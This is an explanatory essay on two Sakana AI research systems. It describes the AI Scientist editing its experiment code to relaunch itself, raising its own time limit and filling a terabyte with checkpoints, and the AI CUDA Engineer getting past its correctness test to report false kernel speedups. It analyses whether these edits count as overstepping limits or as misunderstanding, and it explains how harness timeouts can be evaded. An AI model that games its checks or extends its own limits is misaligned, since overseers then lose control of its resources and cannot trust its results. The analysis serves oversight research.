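# Automated research systems that exploited their own evaluation code: the AI Scientist and the AI CUDA Engineer

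## How an automated research system runs and scores its own work

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, announced The AI Scientist in August 2024. The software used a language model to propose, program and run machine-learning experiments and write up the results as papers. Sakana disclosed that the software had sometimes edited its own experiment code to relaunch itself or extend its time limit. On 20 February 2025, Sakana announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which wrote fast programs for graphics processors. Two days later, in a post reproduced on Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* page, the company acknowledged that readers had found the system bypassing its correctness test, and it had to withdraw its headline speedups.

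The AI Scientist and the AI CUDA Engineer are automated research systems, in which a language model proposes ideas, writes code, runs it and uses the results to decide what to try next. Such systems were new in 2024. By October 2026, *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) took it as given that AI agents attempt long AI research projects from end to end. The paper still counts reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend, as a reason to keep humans involved.

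### The loop

*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) describes a general process in which a system proposes a change, runs the changed version on some tasks, scores it and keeps whichever version it selects. The paper is about agents that rewrite their own supporting code, but the description also fits Sakana's systems.

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) describe each step of one automated research system, the AI Scientist, in *The AI Scientist*. A person supplies a template, a small working program that might, for example, train a toy language model on Shakespeare in a few minutes. The system's language model proposes research directions and rates each one for interest, novelty and feasibility. For a given idea, Aider, a coding assistant that lets a language model edit files, plans a list of experiments and rewrites the experiment script. Other code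 then runs the script. If the script crashes or takes too long, Aider receives the error and can change the code and try again up to four times. If the script finishes, the model takes notes on the results, revises its plan and writes the next experiment, for up to five rounds. It then drafts a paper, a second language-model program reviews the draft, and the review scores can be added to the prompt for the next idea.

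The evaluation harness is the code that runs a candidate program, checks its output, times it and returns a score. In The AI Scientist, the harness mostly runs the script under a time limit and passes back the outcome. In a system that writes graphics programs, the harness does much more. It compiles the program, compares its answers with known good ones and times it.

The AI CUDA Engineer uses a different kind of loop, an evolutionary search (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025). The system samples several programs at once, tests them, and gives the model the better earlier ones as examples for the next round. A falsely high score does extra damage in this search because the program that earned it becomes an example for the model to imitate.

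In either loop, the model learns how it did from text that the harness returns, usually an error message or a number. If an experiment hits its time limit, the model can clear the error by making the experiment faster or by extending the limit. The loop continues the same way after either change unless someone has written a rule that distinguishes them.

### Limits, checks and measurements

A harness does three separate jobs, and code can get round any of them.

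Experiments run under resource limits. A timeout stops a program that runs too long, and a sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts what running code can reach or use. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their system had "minimal direct sandboxing", and they recommend containers (a common kind of sandbox), a cap on storage and no internet access beyond the literature search. Code that gets past a limit costs money and escapes its operators' control, but an experiment that runs for twice the permitted time can still yield a correct number.

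Getting past the check on the output is worse for the science, because the score then belongs to a program that does not do the job. Such checks are always partial. KernelBench, the 250-task benchmark that Sakana used for its graphics programs, tests each candidate on five random inputs and compares its output with that of a trusted reference program (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025). A program that is right on those five inputs passes even if it is wrong on others, as does one that makes the comparison itself come out equal.

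The measurement step then turns a run into a number. Wang and colleagues illustrate tampering at this step with a large, mostly harmless code change in which two lines overwrite the accuracy with a perfect 1.0 just before the program saves it to disk. The underlying program may work as well as before, but the recorded accuracy is false. Measurements can also be wrong without any tampering. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, point out that CPU overhead can dominate the timing of very small GPU programs, so the measured time mostly reflects that overhead rather than the program being tested.

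Wang and colleagues divide the process more finely, into execution, evaluation, selection, recording and the passing of results to later rounds. The coarser division is mostly enough for the two Sakana cases, where the location of the measuring code matters more. In The AI Scientist's language-modelling template, the script that trains the model also saves its losses (its prediction errors) and running time, so The AI Scientist has to edit the same file that takes the measurements. The AI CUDA Engineer's harness measured programs from outside, so a program could mislead it only by exploiting a gap in the test.

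### Kernels and speedups

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor, a chip that does many calculations in parallel. CUDA is Nvidia's system for writing kernels. Most AI researchers never write CUDA code. They use PyTorch, a Python library for neural networks, and when their code multiplies two matrices, PyTorch runs a ready-made kernel, often one that specialists have tuned for years.

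Neural networks repeat the same few operations an enormous number of times, both in training and whenever someone uses the finished model. A kernel that performs one of these operations faster saves GPU time and electricity on every repetition. Good kernels also take a long time to develop. Ouyang and colleagues cite FlashAttention, a fast kernel for the central operation of the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. It appeared in 2022, five years after the Transformer, and adapting it to Nvidia's next generation of chips took until two years after those chips were released. Few people have the skills to write such kernels, which explains the appeal of a machine that could.

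When Ouyang and colleagues published KernelBench in February 2025, the best models they tried, given one attempt, matched PyTorch's speed with correct code on fewer than 20 percent of tasks. Since then, PyTorch's *KernelAgent* post has reported an agent system that writes correct kernels for all 250 KernelBench tasks. *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (Kamahori, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes three prize-winning entries, out of 245 submissions, in which coding agents wrote every line. So the AI CUDA Engineer was attempting something that machines can do, and the problem was in how its work was scored.

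The score is the speedup, which is the running time of a baseline, here the ordinary PyTorch implementation, divided by the running time of the new kernel. If the baseline takes 12 milliseconds, a kernel that takes 8 milliseconds has a speedup of 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5, usually written 1.5x, and saves a third of the time. A kernel that takes 16 milliseconds has a speedup of 0.75x, and any speedup below 1x means the kernel is slower than the baseline.

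If a kernel skips the calculation and returns in 0.1 milliseconds, the same division gives a speedup of 120x. The ratio has no upper limit, and the fastest program is one that does nothing, so a speedup is only meaningful if the correctness check is reliable. KernelBench includes this check in its main metric, the share of tasks on which a kernel is both correct *and* faster than the baseline by more than a chosen factor. If the check wrongly passes incorrect kernels, the metric favours programs that skip the work. One such program can also distort the average across tasks. If nine tasks have a real speedup of 1.5x and a tenth has a false speedup of 120x, the average is about 13x, while the median stays at 1.5x.

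### Reward hacking

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, define reward hacking as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. Their paper collects 26 anecdotes of AI systems that surprised researchers, ranging from superhuman play at Go and poker to reward hacking. The word "reward" comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to raise a numerical signal. Neither Sakana system trained its language model on the score. Both repeatedly called existing models and kept what worked, so applying the term to them extends it to search as well as training.

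It makes no claim about intent. NIST, the US standards agency, takes the same position in a late 2025 page on cheating in AI evaluations. It says that a measurement's validity depends on whether the solution violated the evaluator's intent, and that whether the model understood this is a separate question. That seems the right place to start, since anyone can establish from the code that a score was false, while a model's "motives" are hard to establish.

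In the standard older example, from 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues trained an agent on the racing game CoastRunners with the game's score as its reward, expecting that a high score would mean finishing the race. The boat instead circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, but scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

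Dharna and colleagues distinguish a flawed reward, as in the boat race, from a flawed environment, where the goal is sensible but a bug lets a program meet it without doing the task. They acknowledge that the distinction is not sharp, but a kernel that gets past a faulty check is closer to the second case.

AI safety writers expected systems to exploit their evaluations long before language models could write research code, and their reasoning does not depend on any particular technology. Designers can seldom score exactly what they want, so they score a proxy that a computer can measure. A search for high scores then favors anything that raises the score, including methods the designers never considered. People often cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A stronger search also tries more possibilities, so a test that nobody has exploited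 yet may only have been tried against weak searches.

Two of the stories in Dharna and colleagues' collection relate to those steps. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search, without a neural network, to look for circuits that would produce a steady 25 kHz signal. Some of the high-scoring circuits were radio receivers that amplified signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. In 2024 Martin Klissarov and colleagues set an agent to find the Oracle, a character deep in the dungeons of the game NetHack. The agent achieved an unprecedented 40 percent success rate by staying on the first level and eating a hallucinogenic mold, after which monsters changed their appearance at random until one looked like the Oracle. Earlier, weaker algorithms had never found this trick in the same environment. The researchers guessed that their agent found it because a language model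 had shaped its rewards and made it a better explorer.

Dharna and colleagues think that a language model's background knowledge mainly gives the search better tools, and has not led it to do tasks as a person would understand them. That had been a reasonable hope, because language models, unlike a boat-racing agent, are trained on a great deal of text about races, tests and cheating. The researchers' evidence is a set of anecdotes picked because they surprised somebody, so it shows that the failure occurs under many different methods but not how often. NIST adds that a model that can write and run code has far more ways to interact with its test than one that can only answer questions, and so more ways to pass it wrongly.

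### A false score as a research result

A few seconds of video are enough to see that something is wrong with the boat's behavior, but a research system outputs a table, a paper or a number, and most readers will never look at the run that produced it.

Lu and colleagues found that some of the language models designed by their system, The AI Scientist, got better scores by leaking information from later words in the text they were supposed to predict. The resulting papers looked impressive, but the researchers call such results "deceptive". The system's automated reviewer works from the text of the finished manuscript, so it was unlikely to catch a fault that existed only in the code. The researchers advise readers not to take the system's findings at face value and to check the implementation by hand. This is sound advice, but the checking would cost far more than the paper itself, which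 undercuts the system's selling point of a complete paper for about $15. The approach has since gained standing with its publication in *Nature*, which UBC Computer Science announced in *Researchers create an "AI Scientist" that conducts its own scientific research* (2026).

Li and colleagues had the same difficulty when they used agents to build benchmarks for other AI systems. The agents were supposed to make hard tasks, so low scores from those systems counted as success. But a broken task or a faulty grader also produces low scores, and an agent optimizing only for low scores can make its tasks impossible. Li and colleagues had to add a separate review of the benchmark itself.

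False results can also spread beyond their first readers. In February 2025, Lange and colleagues published their claims for the AI CUDA Engineer along with a dataset of more than 17,000 kernels. They described the kernels as verified and suggested that others use the dataset to fine-tune new models.

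## What The AI Scientist changed in its own code

The AI Scientist's best-known misbehavior mostly affected the computers it ran on, not the results it reported. Sakana AI unveiled the system on 13 August 2024 (SiliconANGLE, *Sakana AI creates an ‘AI Scientist’ to automate scientific research and discovery*, 2024), along with a paper by Lu and colleagues. The paper describes four incidents in a paragraph on safe code execution. Sakana AI's announcement covers two of them and adds screenshots of the model's edits and the reasons it gave. All four involved ordinary Python code, and what that code could do depended on which program was running the other.

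### From template to reviewed paper

A person supplies the template, a folder whose main file is the experiment script, experiment.py. The folder also holds a plotting script and an empty conference paper for the system to fill in. Lu and colleagues used three templates. One trains diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step, on simple two-dimensional shapes. Another trains a small language model. The third is for studying "grokking", in which a network suddenly does well on new examples long after it has fitted its training data.

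*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a later and fuller account of the system, includes its prompts. The prompt for ideas contains the whole experiment script, describes the language model as "an ambitious AI PhD student" and asks for the next idea, using only the code and data provided. The model gets three rounds to refine an idea. It can then search Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, for up to ten rounds to check that the idea is new.

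Aider, the coding assistant, receives the idea, the results of the unmodified script and a limit of five runs. According to its prompt, after each change "we will run the command" `python experiment.py`, with an output folder numbered for that run. "We" refers to the harness, a separate program that the prompt does not otherwise describe.

This version limited each experiment to 7,200 seconds (two hours) and graph drawing to 600 seconds, according to Yamada and colleagues. With five experiments, each allowed a first attempt and four retries, one idea could take 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 hours if every attempt ran to the limit. In practice, experiments rarely came close to the limit. A batch of about 50 ideas took roughly 12 hours on eight GPUs, or under two GPU-hours per idea in total.

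Lu and colleagues follow one idea through a run on the diffusion template. The model proposed splitting the network into two branches, one for overall shape and one for detail, with a learned weighting between them, and rated the idea 9 out of 10 for interest. Aider rewrote the network, ran the script, read the results and adjusted the design over several rounds. Training on each of the four datasets took about 37 seconds with the original script and about 75 seconds with the final version, so training the final version on all four took around five minutes of the two hours available.

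The system then wrote an 11-page paper. It writes section by section from its notes and graphs, with up to 20 rounds of searching for references. The numbers in the main results table matched the logs, but the text around them was less reliable. On one dataset the error had risen from 0.090 to 0.093, and the paper reported this as a 3.3 percent improvement. It also named the wrong GPU model, though the system had no way of knowing which one was used. The automated reviewer, built on GPT-4o, then filled in the review form used by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It gave the paper 5 out of 10 and recommended rejection. On a balanced set of real submissions, the reviewer's accept-or-reject decisions were right 65 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for human reviewers in an earlier experiment.

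Lu and colleagues tried four language models (Claude Sonnet 3.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek Coder and Llama 3.1 405B) on each of the three templates. Across their tables, 515 ideas passed the system's own novelty check, and 317 of those completed their experiments. Around two in five failed at the coding stage, so a model often had an error message to fix and a few attempts left.

### The script that relaunched itself

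In one run, the model added a line to the experiment script that made it launch another copy of itself. Lu and colleagues report that the number of Python processes (running copies of the program) grew uncontrollably until a person stepped in.

Sakana AI published screenshots that show the reason the model gave for the edit: "This will ensure the next experiment is automatically started after the current one completes". The harness already did this. The prompt said so, but a reader could take its wording as an instruction to make the command run. The model wrote this explanation along with the edit, so it shows how the model described the task but doesn't establish what caused the edit. Still, the stated reason is mundane and unrelated to gaining resources or avoiding shutdown.

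The program that multiplied was an ordinary script for training a small neural network. Neither the language model nor the rest of The AI Scientist copied itself, though the announcement's description of the system "launching its own execution script" makes that easy to miss.

Lu and colleagues mention "a system call" without naming the function. The plainest way to do this in Python is os.system, which hands a command to the operating system and waits until the command has finished. The waiting is what makes the copies pile up:

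1. The harness starts the script as process 0. It trains its model, reaches the new line, starts process 1 and waits.
2. Process 1 runs the same file, so it contains the same line. It trains, starts process 2 and waits.
3. Process 0 can't exit before process 1 does, and process 1 can't exit before process 2 does. The chain has no last link, so none of them ever exits.

After *n* relaunches, at least *n* + 1 processes are alive, with one working and *n* waiting. There may be more, because os.system also starts a small command interpreter each time, which may stay alive too. If each copy takes three minutes, there are at least 21 processes after an hour and 241 after 12 hours. The waiting copies use almost no processor time, but each one keeps its memory, possibly including GPU memory, so the machine eventually runs out.

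The outcome would depend on where the relaunching line was and how it started the next copy. If the line were near the top of the file, each copy would launch the next within seconds and never reach its training code. If the line used a function that starts a program without waiting for it to finish, each copy would finish and exit, so the relaunching would continue forever with only about one copy alive at a time. The reported growth in processes therefore suggests that the script either used a call that waits, such as os.system, or started several copies at once.

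The harness's own limits would have done little to stop this. It counts only the runs it starts itself, so the extra copies fall outside the budget of five. Its time limit has a similar gap, because Python's usual function for running a program under a time limit kills the program it started but not any programs that one has started. Killing process 0 after two hours would leave process 1 and its descendants running. The harness would then report a timeout to Aider and try again, and if Aider left the line in place, the new attempt would start a second chain beside the old one. This may be why a person had to stop the processes, although Lu and colleagues don't discuss this.

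### The longer time limit

Lu and colleagues write that when experiments ran over time, the system sometimes tried to give itself a longer limit by changing the code, and did not look for a way to make the experiment faster. In the example that Sakana AI published, the model wrote that the second run had timed out after 7,200 seconds. Its proposed fixes included "Increase the timeout limit or add a mechanism to handle timeouts". The edit raised a limit in experiment.py from two hours to four.

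The AI Scientist could have trained for fewer steps, used a smaller network or dropped a dataset, but each of these would have changed the experiment, and some would have made its results worse. Raising the time limit was easier and left the experiment unchanged. Someone who had set the limit to control costs would object, but someone who had guessed how long the script needed might have made the same edit.

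How much the edit achieved depends on where the limit was. A script can limit itself by noting the time when it starts, checking the clock now and then, and stopping once too much time has passed. A harness can also limit the script from outside, by starting it as a separate process and having the operating system kill it at the deadline. If a script has both limits, it stops at whichever comes first:

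actual limit = min(limit inside the script, limit in the harness)

If the script's own time limit and the harness's limit are both two hours, raising the script's limit to four has no effect, because the harness still kills the script after two. If the harness allows eight hours, the same edit lets the script run for four. Without a harness limit, the script can also run for four hours, and a later edit could raise that to forty.

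Editing the script doesn't change the outside limit, because that number is in a different file, which another process has already loaded into memory. A script without a sandbox usually has the same permissions as the harness, though, so it could in principle rewrite the harness's file or shut the harness down. Nobody reported The AI Scientist doing either. Of its two best-known edits, the relaunch was the bigger threat to an outside time limit, because a relaunched copy can outlive the process that the harness is monitoring. The model did not describe that edit as having anything to do with time.

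The limit in the screenshot was inside the experiment script, whereas the 7,200-second limit that Yamada and colleagues describe applies to each run of the script. If the run in the screenshot had both limits, the edit had no effect. If it had only the one inside the script, the experiment got two more hours. Neither Lu and colleagues nor Sakana AI says whether the longer run went ahead. People still dispute whether changing the number broke any rule, since the model's job was to edit that file.

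### The terabyte and the unfamiliar libraries

In another run, Aider changed the code to save a checkpoint at every update step, and the files took up nearly a terabyte. A checkpoint is a copy of a model's current state, which researchers save from time to time so that they can resume training after a crash or go back to an earlier version. An update step is one small adjustment to the model, and even a small training run has thousands of them. The diffusion template has 10,000 for each of its four datasets, so a checkpoint of only 25 megabytes at every step would come to 40,000 × 25 megabytes, or one terabyte. (Lu and colleagues don't specify which template was involved.)

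Saving every step looks like plain waste. It did not improve a score, and there was no storage limit to get around. It also produced no error message for the model to respond to, at least until the disk filled up.

Lu and colleagues also write that the system occasionally imported unfamiliar Python libraries, which they considered a further safety concern, but they don't name the libraries or report any harm. The concern is still reasonable, because importing a library runs its code with the same permissions as the script. If the system can also install packages from the internet, it can run code that nobody on the team has read.

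The paper doesn't report how often these incidents happened. It describes them with phrases like "in one run", "in another run", "in some cases" and "occasionally", without counts, and doesn't identify which of the four language models made which edit. The published account is consistent with a handful of incidents, which would be rare among several hundred attempted ideas, or a few dozen, which would not.

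### Containment, then and later

The sandboxing that Lu and colleagues recommended would have dealt with some of these incidents. A storage limit would have stopped the checkpoints from filling a terabyte, and blocking internet access would have kept the system from downloading new libraries. Shutting down a container ends every process inside it, including relaunched copies that the harness did not start, which a simple time limit does not do. But until somebody shuts it down, a container with no limit on processes or memory still lets those copies pile up.

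The developers also reported benefits from the same lack of restrictions. They had forgotten to create a results folder in the grokking template, and in every run that produced a paper, the system found and fixed the mistake. It also drew useful graphs that nobody had requested. Most of these benefits would remain in a sandbox, which restricts what code can access but not what it can contain. Locking the experiment script would stop the system from doing its research, which it does by editing that file.

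By June 2026, when Yamada and colleagues published their account, the team had also built a version that needs no template. It writes its own code from scratch and tries many variations in a branching search, where each attempt is a node. If the code crashes, the system marks the node as buggy and may later create a new node to repair it. A node can run for at most an hour, and a whole paper can take at most 15 hours. A single driver program starts the experiments and monitors them for timeouts, so the time limit is enforced outside the code that the model writes. One of three papers that this version wrote for a 2025 workshop scored above the average acceptance threshold, but the team's own check of its code found that about 57 percent of the test data overlapped with the training data. The team withdrew the paper, as planned.

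The 2026 account changed much less on safety. Its supplement repeats all four incidents in nearly the same words as in 2024 and still describes the current implementation as having "minimal direct sandboxing". The main addition is a recommended limit on process usage, needed because of the relaunch, alongside the existing one on storage. The supplement's description of the template-free version sounds stricter, with generated code able to interact with the operating system only through controlled reading and writing of files in a folder for each run. That is hard to reconcile with "minimal direct sandboxing". In the same description, the driver launches experiments with Python's subprocess module, which does not restrict anything on its own, since a program started that way normally has the same permissions as the program that started it. The stricter passage may describe how the system is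 meant to exchange data rather than a barrier that would stop a script from doing something else.

Other teams have built in more of these protections. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes a research system in which the coding agent sets its own timeout up to a fixed maximum, and the system also caps the storage that the code can use. The agent can request more time, which is often a normal part of research, but it can't change the final limit, so an edit like The AI Scientist's would be harmless.

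*AutoResearchClaw* (2026) addresses the relaunch more directly. Its system checks each script before running it and rejects any that call os.system or Python's subprocess functions. A list of forbidden names can't cover every way of starting a process, so the container the script runs in also matters. By default, each experiment gets 8 gigabytes of memory, five to ten minutes of running time and no network connection while it runs, and the system deletes the container afterwards. If a chain of relaunched scripts slipped past the check, it would hit the memory limit or end with the container.

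The agents in *Infinity Machine* (2026) can rewrite much of their own harness, which makes containment harder. The system runs them in fresh containers with the network off by default, and it keeps the scoring code and its own core code outside those containers. It rejects any edit that changes a protected file, and it stops an agent at its next model call once the agent has used up its budget. The stated principle is that containment should not rely on "the model's cooperation". The 2024 setup mostly did rely on it, and the model was not clearly told which limits it was meant to leave alone.

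## Whether The AI Scientist broke a limit or edited a file it was told to edit

Lu and colleagues wrote that the system was "bypassing the experimenter's imposed constraints" by extending its time limit, and that this had possible implications for AI safety. Their wording implies that the model was supposed to leave the limit alone. One commentator went much further and treated the incidents as an early case of an AI seeking resources. A reader of the released code replied that the model had only edited the file it was told to edit.

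### The resource-seeking reading

Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), who writes a newsletter on AI, summed up the incidents in *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger* as "More compute, more storage, more copies of itself." Mowshowitz was alluding to instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same things, such as resources and their own survival, because these help with almost any goal. Nobody gave The AI Scientist the goal of using more computing time, but on this reading it sought more time anyway because that made it more likely to finish a paper.

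Mowshowitz called the case "a harmless toy example" and was glad to have it as an early sign of worse problems. He advised anyone who lets a model write and run code to at least sandbox it, as Lu and colleagues also recommend. He also quoted a more careful view from Anders Sandberg, a researcher on long-term risks. Sandberg thought the incidents resembled the behavior of EURISKO, a self-modifying program from the late 1970s, but wrote that much depended on how well the model understood what it was trying to do. He asked how it scored on situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances. One commenter, who found the post overconfident, pointed out that the models in question were generally bad at this.

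Two of the three incidents that make Mowshowitz's summary persuasive are weaker evidence than they seem. The copies were of a script that trained a small neural network, not of the AI. The system used the storage for a terabyte of checkpoints that it had no apparent use for. Mowshowitz also described the system as "downloading bizarre Python libraries", but Lu and colleagues mention only importing unfamiliar ones, and a script can import a library that is already installed. The longer time limit is therefore the only incident in which the system tried to get more of something it could plainly use.

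### What the released code contains

The reply came from nostalgebraist, a user on the forum LessWrong, and depends on which file contains the time limit. The model edits the experiment script, experiment.py, while the harness is in a separate file, perform_experiments.py. In the released version, the two-hour limit is in the harness, and as far as nostalgebraist could tell, the model cannot change that file and may not even see it.

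The edit in Sakana AI's screenshot was to the experiment script. The edited code compared the current time, from Python's time.time(), with a variable named og_t0. The released templates use a variable of that name to time their own training, while the released harness implements its timeout quite differently. The model's explanation of the edit also named experiment.py as the file to modify. Sakana AI's phrase "its own execution script" is therefore misleading, since most readers would take it to mean the software that runs The AI Scientist.

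None of the released templates stops itself after a set time, so the limit in the screenshot must have come from somewhere else. Nostalgebraist supposed that an earlier version of the template had included one. The model could also have written it. Its list of fixes included adding "a mechanism to handle timeouts", and Dharna and colleagues, who reproduce the screenshot, write in their caption that the system "doubled down" on changing the timeout from two hours to four. That may only be a pun, but it could also mean that the model had already changed the limit at least once. If the developers set the limit, the model raised a number they had chosen, but if the model set it, the model was revising its own code and the phrase "imposed constraints" would not fit.

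Nostalgebraist also argued that nothing told the model to leave the timeout alone. The prompt for running experiments, which Lu and colleagues print in an appendix, supports this. It does not mention a time limit or explain that one file belongs to the experiment and another to the system running it. Going by this prompt, the model would have learned of the two-hour limit only when a run hit it, from a message that gave no reason for the limit. Nostalgebraist conceded that the earlier code behind the screenshot may have contained a comment asking the model not to change the timeout.

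The prompt does state one limit, the number of runs. If each copy counts as a run, the relaunching script exceeded that limit almost immediately. This is the closest thing to a broken rule in the record, and nostalgebraist did not discuss it. But the model wrote that it wanted the "next experiment" to start, which suggests that it meant to use its allotted runs one after another rather than get extra ones.

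The prompt made that mistake easier. It instructs the model to plan a list of experiments, with the note that "we will run the command" after each change and that the change "MUST USE THIS COMMAND FORMAT". The last instruction is meant to stop the model from writing a script that needs extra command-line arguments. Nostalgebraist pointed out that "use this command format" can also sound like an instruction to run the command, in which case a script that ran the command itself would seem to comply.

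That explanation is plausible, but it is still a guess about how a language model interpreted a sentence. Every idea that reached the coding stage should have come with much the same prompt, yet Lu and colleagues report the relaunch in only one run. This is compatible with the explanation, because an ambiguous prompt can make an error more likely without making it common. The prompt for drawing graphs has almost the same wording ("We will be running the command") but lacks the line in capitals, and nobody has reported a plotting script that relaunched itself. This fits nostalgebraist's view that the capitals contributed to the error, though plotting is also a single step with no "next experiment" to start.

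People's positions in the dispute did not depend only on how much they worried about AI. Another commenter complained that AI pessimists rarely fact-check arguments for pessimism. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and was one of the people the commenter had in mind, disagreed, writing that he had begun a similar correction himself before he saw that nostalgebraist had "basically made the right points".

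### The junior engineer

A different commenter on the post compared the system to a junior engineer. Software teams run automated tests on new code, and inexperienced engineers sometimes get their code to pass by raising a timeout or changing what a test checks, without justifying the change. The commenter attributed this to misunderstanding rather than deceit, because these engineers think the goal is to pass the tests, when it is to find out whether the code works. To this commenter, the model's explanations also sounded like the first fix that came to mind for someone with a shallow understanding of the task.

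The commenter added that the motive may not matter much, because a system will remove a limit whether it treats the limit as an obstacle to a passing result or fully understands the limit and seeks more resources. The commenter would call the outcome misaligned in either case, but rejected the claim that it was clear evidence of instrumental convergence.

This view accounts for the time limit better than either of the others. Nostalgebraist is right that the model had permission to edit the file, but permission to edit a file does not cover every possible edit. Someone who told a research assistant only that they could change the experiment script, and then found that the assistant had doubled the running time, would probably be annoyed but not alarmed. The assistant should have asked why the run had a limit. The AI Scientist could not ask anyone, because the only thing the model can do in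 the loop is make another attempt at the code.

The comparison is weaker on whether motive matters. The computer runs for four hours whatever the motive, but the motive affects what would prevent a repeat. A sentence in the prompt explaining the limit should be enough for a system that misunderstood it, but would do little to stop one that understood it and changed it to get more time. Nobody seems to have tested this by adding the sentence and counting how often the edit recurs.

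### A sandbox that appeared later

The developers' description of the sandboxing has changed. In 2024 Lu and colleagues wrote that the system had "minimal direct sandboxing in the code", and Sakana AI's announcement described sandboxing as a possible mitigation. In the 2026 collection by Dharna and colleagues, The AI Scientist's developers say they let it run code "within a controlled sandbox" and that "despite this" it "occasionally tried sneaky ways to run code for longer". The story's heading describes the system as breaking out of constraints. Cong Lu and Jeff Clune worked on both papers, so an outsider's misunderstanding can't explain the difference.

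The two accounts can be partly reconciled. The 2024 phrase refers to the code, so the team may have run the whole system inside a container or on an isolated machine that the software did not provide. Or "sandbox" in 2026 may be a loose name for the harness, with its separate folder for each run and its two-hour limit. Dharna and colleagues do mention the sandbox and the "hardcoded time limits" together. The accounts of the relaunch are also compatible. In the 2024 account, the processes multiplied until a person stepped in, and in the 2026 account, the script called itself endlessly and crashed. Both could describe the same incident.

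The system is less likely to have run in a sandbox of the usual kind, which restricts what the code can use. Such a sandbox is supposed to prevent a terabyte of checkpoints and an uncontrolled number of processes. Lu and colleagues also recommended strict sandboxing to anyone running the system, which suggests that it was not already in place. Even if there was a good sandbox, none of the reported edits escaped it, because the code could already relaunch scripts, save checkpoints and extend its time limit.

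The word "sneaky" is also hard to square with the record. In both published screenshots, the model explained in plain English, next to the change, what it was changing and why. The developers' statement also cites the relaunch as an example of trying to run code for longer, but the model's stated reason for the relaunch was unrelated to time. The statement seems to merge two incidents into one story about a system trying to get more running time, and that story is closer to Mowshowitz's reading than the original paper was.

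Dharna and colleagues add in their 2026 account that the relaunching call was os.system, which fits the way the processes piled up. Their caption places that call "within the experiment script" but also describes both edits as changes to the system's "own execution scripts".

A log of the two runs would settle most of this, but none is public. Sakana AI announced that it was releasing the code and "full experimental results", but nostalgebraist found nothing in the released logs that matched either screenshot. The screenshots probably came from development runs before the final experiments, when the code was different. Nostalgebraist asked for clarification on the project's GitHub page. Without the logs, nobody outside the team can check who wrote the limit in the script, whether a comment protected it, or what the model had tried before it raised the number.

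### How often the system simply failed

Independent tests also bear on the dispute, because a system that often can't get its code to run is unlikely to be acting strategically. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025) tested the released system on a small program that recommends films, with GPT-4o as the language model and a prompt that asked for energy savings. Of twelve ideas, two of them supplied by the researchers, five never ran because of coding errors, with the system "often cycling through flawed versions of the same code".

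The experiments that did run had problems too. One tested e-fold cross-validation, which uses less compute than standard cross-validation, a method that checks a model on several slices of the data. The plan was to try two, three, four and five slices. The system left the number at two throughout and did not rerun the standard method for comparison, and e-fold then came out ahead, which by design it can't do. This looks related to the relaunching error, since in both cases the system seems to have lost track of what happens between runs. Another paper presented a drop in training time from 116 to 115 seconds as a gain in efficiency, though memory use had gone up. Four of the seven finished papers contained wrong or invented numbers.

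Papoyan (2025), in *AI Scientist in Practice*, repeated the exercise on a laptop as a student at the University of Siegen, where Beel also works. Three of eight experiments failed. In those that ran, the system changed less than 1 percent of the code between attempts.

These failure rates, 42 and 38 percent, are close to the two in five that Lu and colleagues' own tables imply, which is some evidence that the small tests are not flukes. On their own the tests prove little, because five failures in twelve are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20 to 70 percent, and both tests used the same film ratings, the same kind of template and the same version of GPT-4o. Beel and colleagues acknowledge that their test was narrow.

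Neither test could have shown much about time limits. Training took about two minutes in the one experiment for which Beel and colleagues quote a time, so the system would hardly have hit the two-hour limit or had a reason to raise it. The tests are better evidence on the relaunch and the checkpoints, which bad code is enough to explain. They also count against a deliberate plan behind the longer limit, but only weakly, because even a poor programmer can change a 2 to a 4 and know what it does.

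### Which reading fits each incident

For the relaunch, nostalgebraist's reading is clearly the best. The model's stated reason matches a misreading that the prompt invites, and the result was useless for the experiment. Extra processes would help an agent trying to gain computing power only if they did something for it, and most of these were waiting for another copy to finish. At most, the script broke the limit on the number of runs, and it did so by accident.

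The time limit is harder to judge. The model edited a file it was supposed to edit, and no known instruction protected the limit, so "broke out" is wrong. But the developers did want experiments to end after two hours, and the model chose to raise the limit when it could have shortened the experiment. The junior engineer comparison fits this best. Mowshowitz's reading has some basis, since more running time did serve the task, but it requires the model to have wanted time as a resource, and the published explanation shows only a failed run and a list of possible fixes. This verdict would shift toward a broken limit if a log showed the model reading an instruction to stay under two hours and then raising the limit, and away from one if a log showed that the model had written the limit itself.

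The checkpoints support neither side. There was no limit to break, and nostalgebraist thought saving them was "very obviously" not resource-seeking in the relevant sense.

No one can judge the unfamiliar libraries without knowing their names. Programmers often import libraries their colleagues have never heard of, and the security concern would be the same even if the model's motives were known to be innocent.

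## How the AI CUDA Engineer wrote and selected kernels

The AI CUDA Engineer's prompts were clearer than the vague one that was partly at issue in the argument over The AI Scientist. The translation prompt called for code that performs the "exact same operation" as the PyTorch original and included a warning that the code would be thoroughly tested. The optimization prompt included an instruction to make sure the kernel returned the correct result. Lange and colleagues print both prompts in their report, dated 20 February 2025, the day of the announcement. Sakana AI later revised the report without changing the date, as shown by the thanks in its online copy to the Twitter user who helped find the fault. The pipeline probably worked as the revised copy describes, but some of the speedups in that copy differ from those Sakana first announced.

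### From PyTorch code to a working kernel

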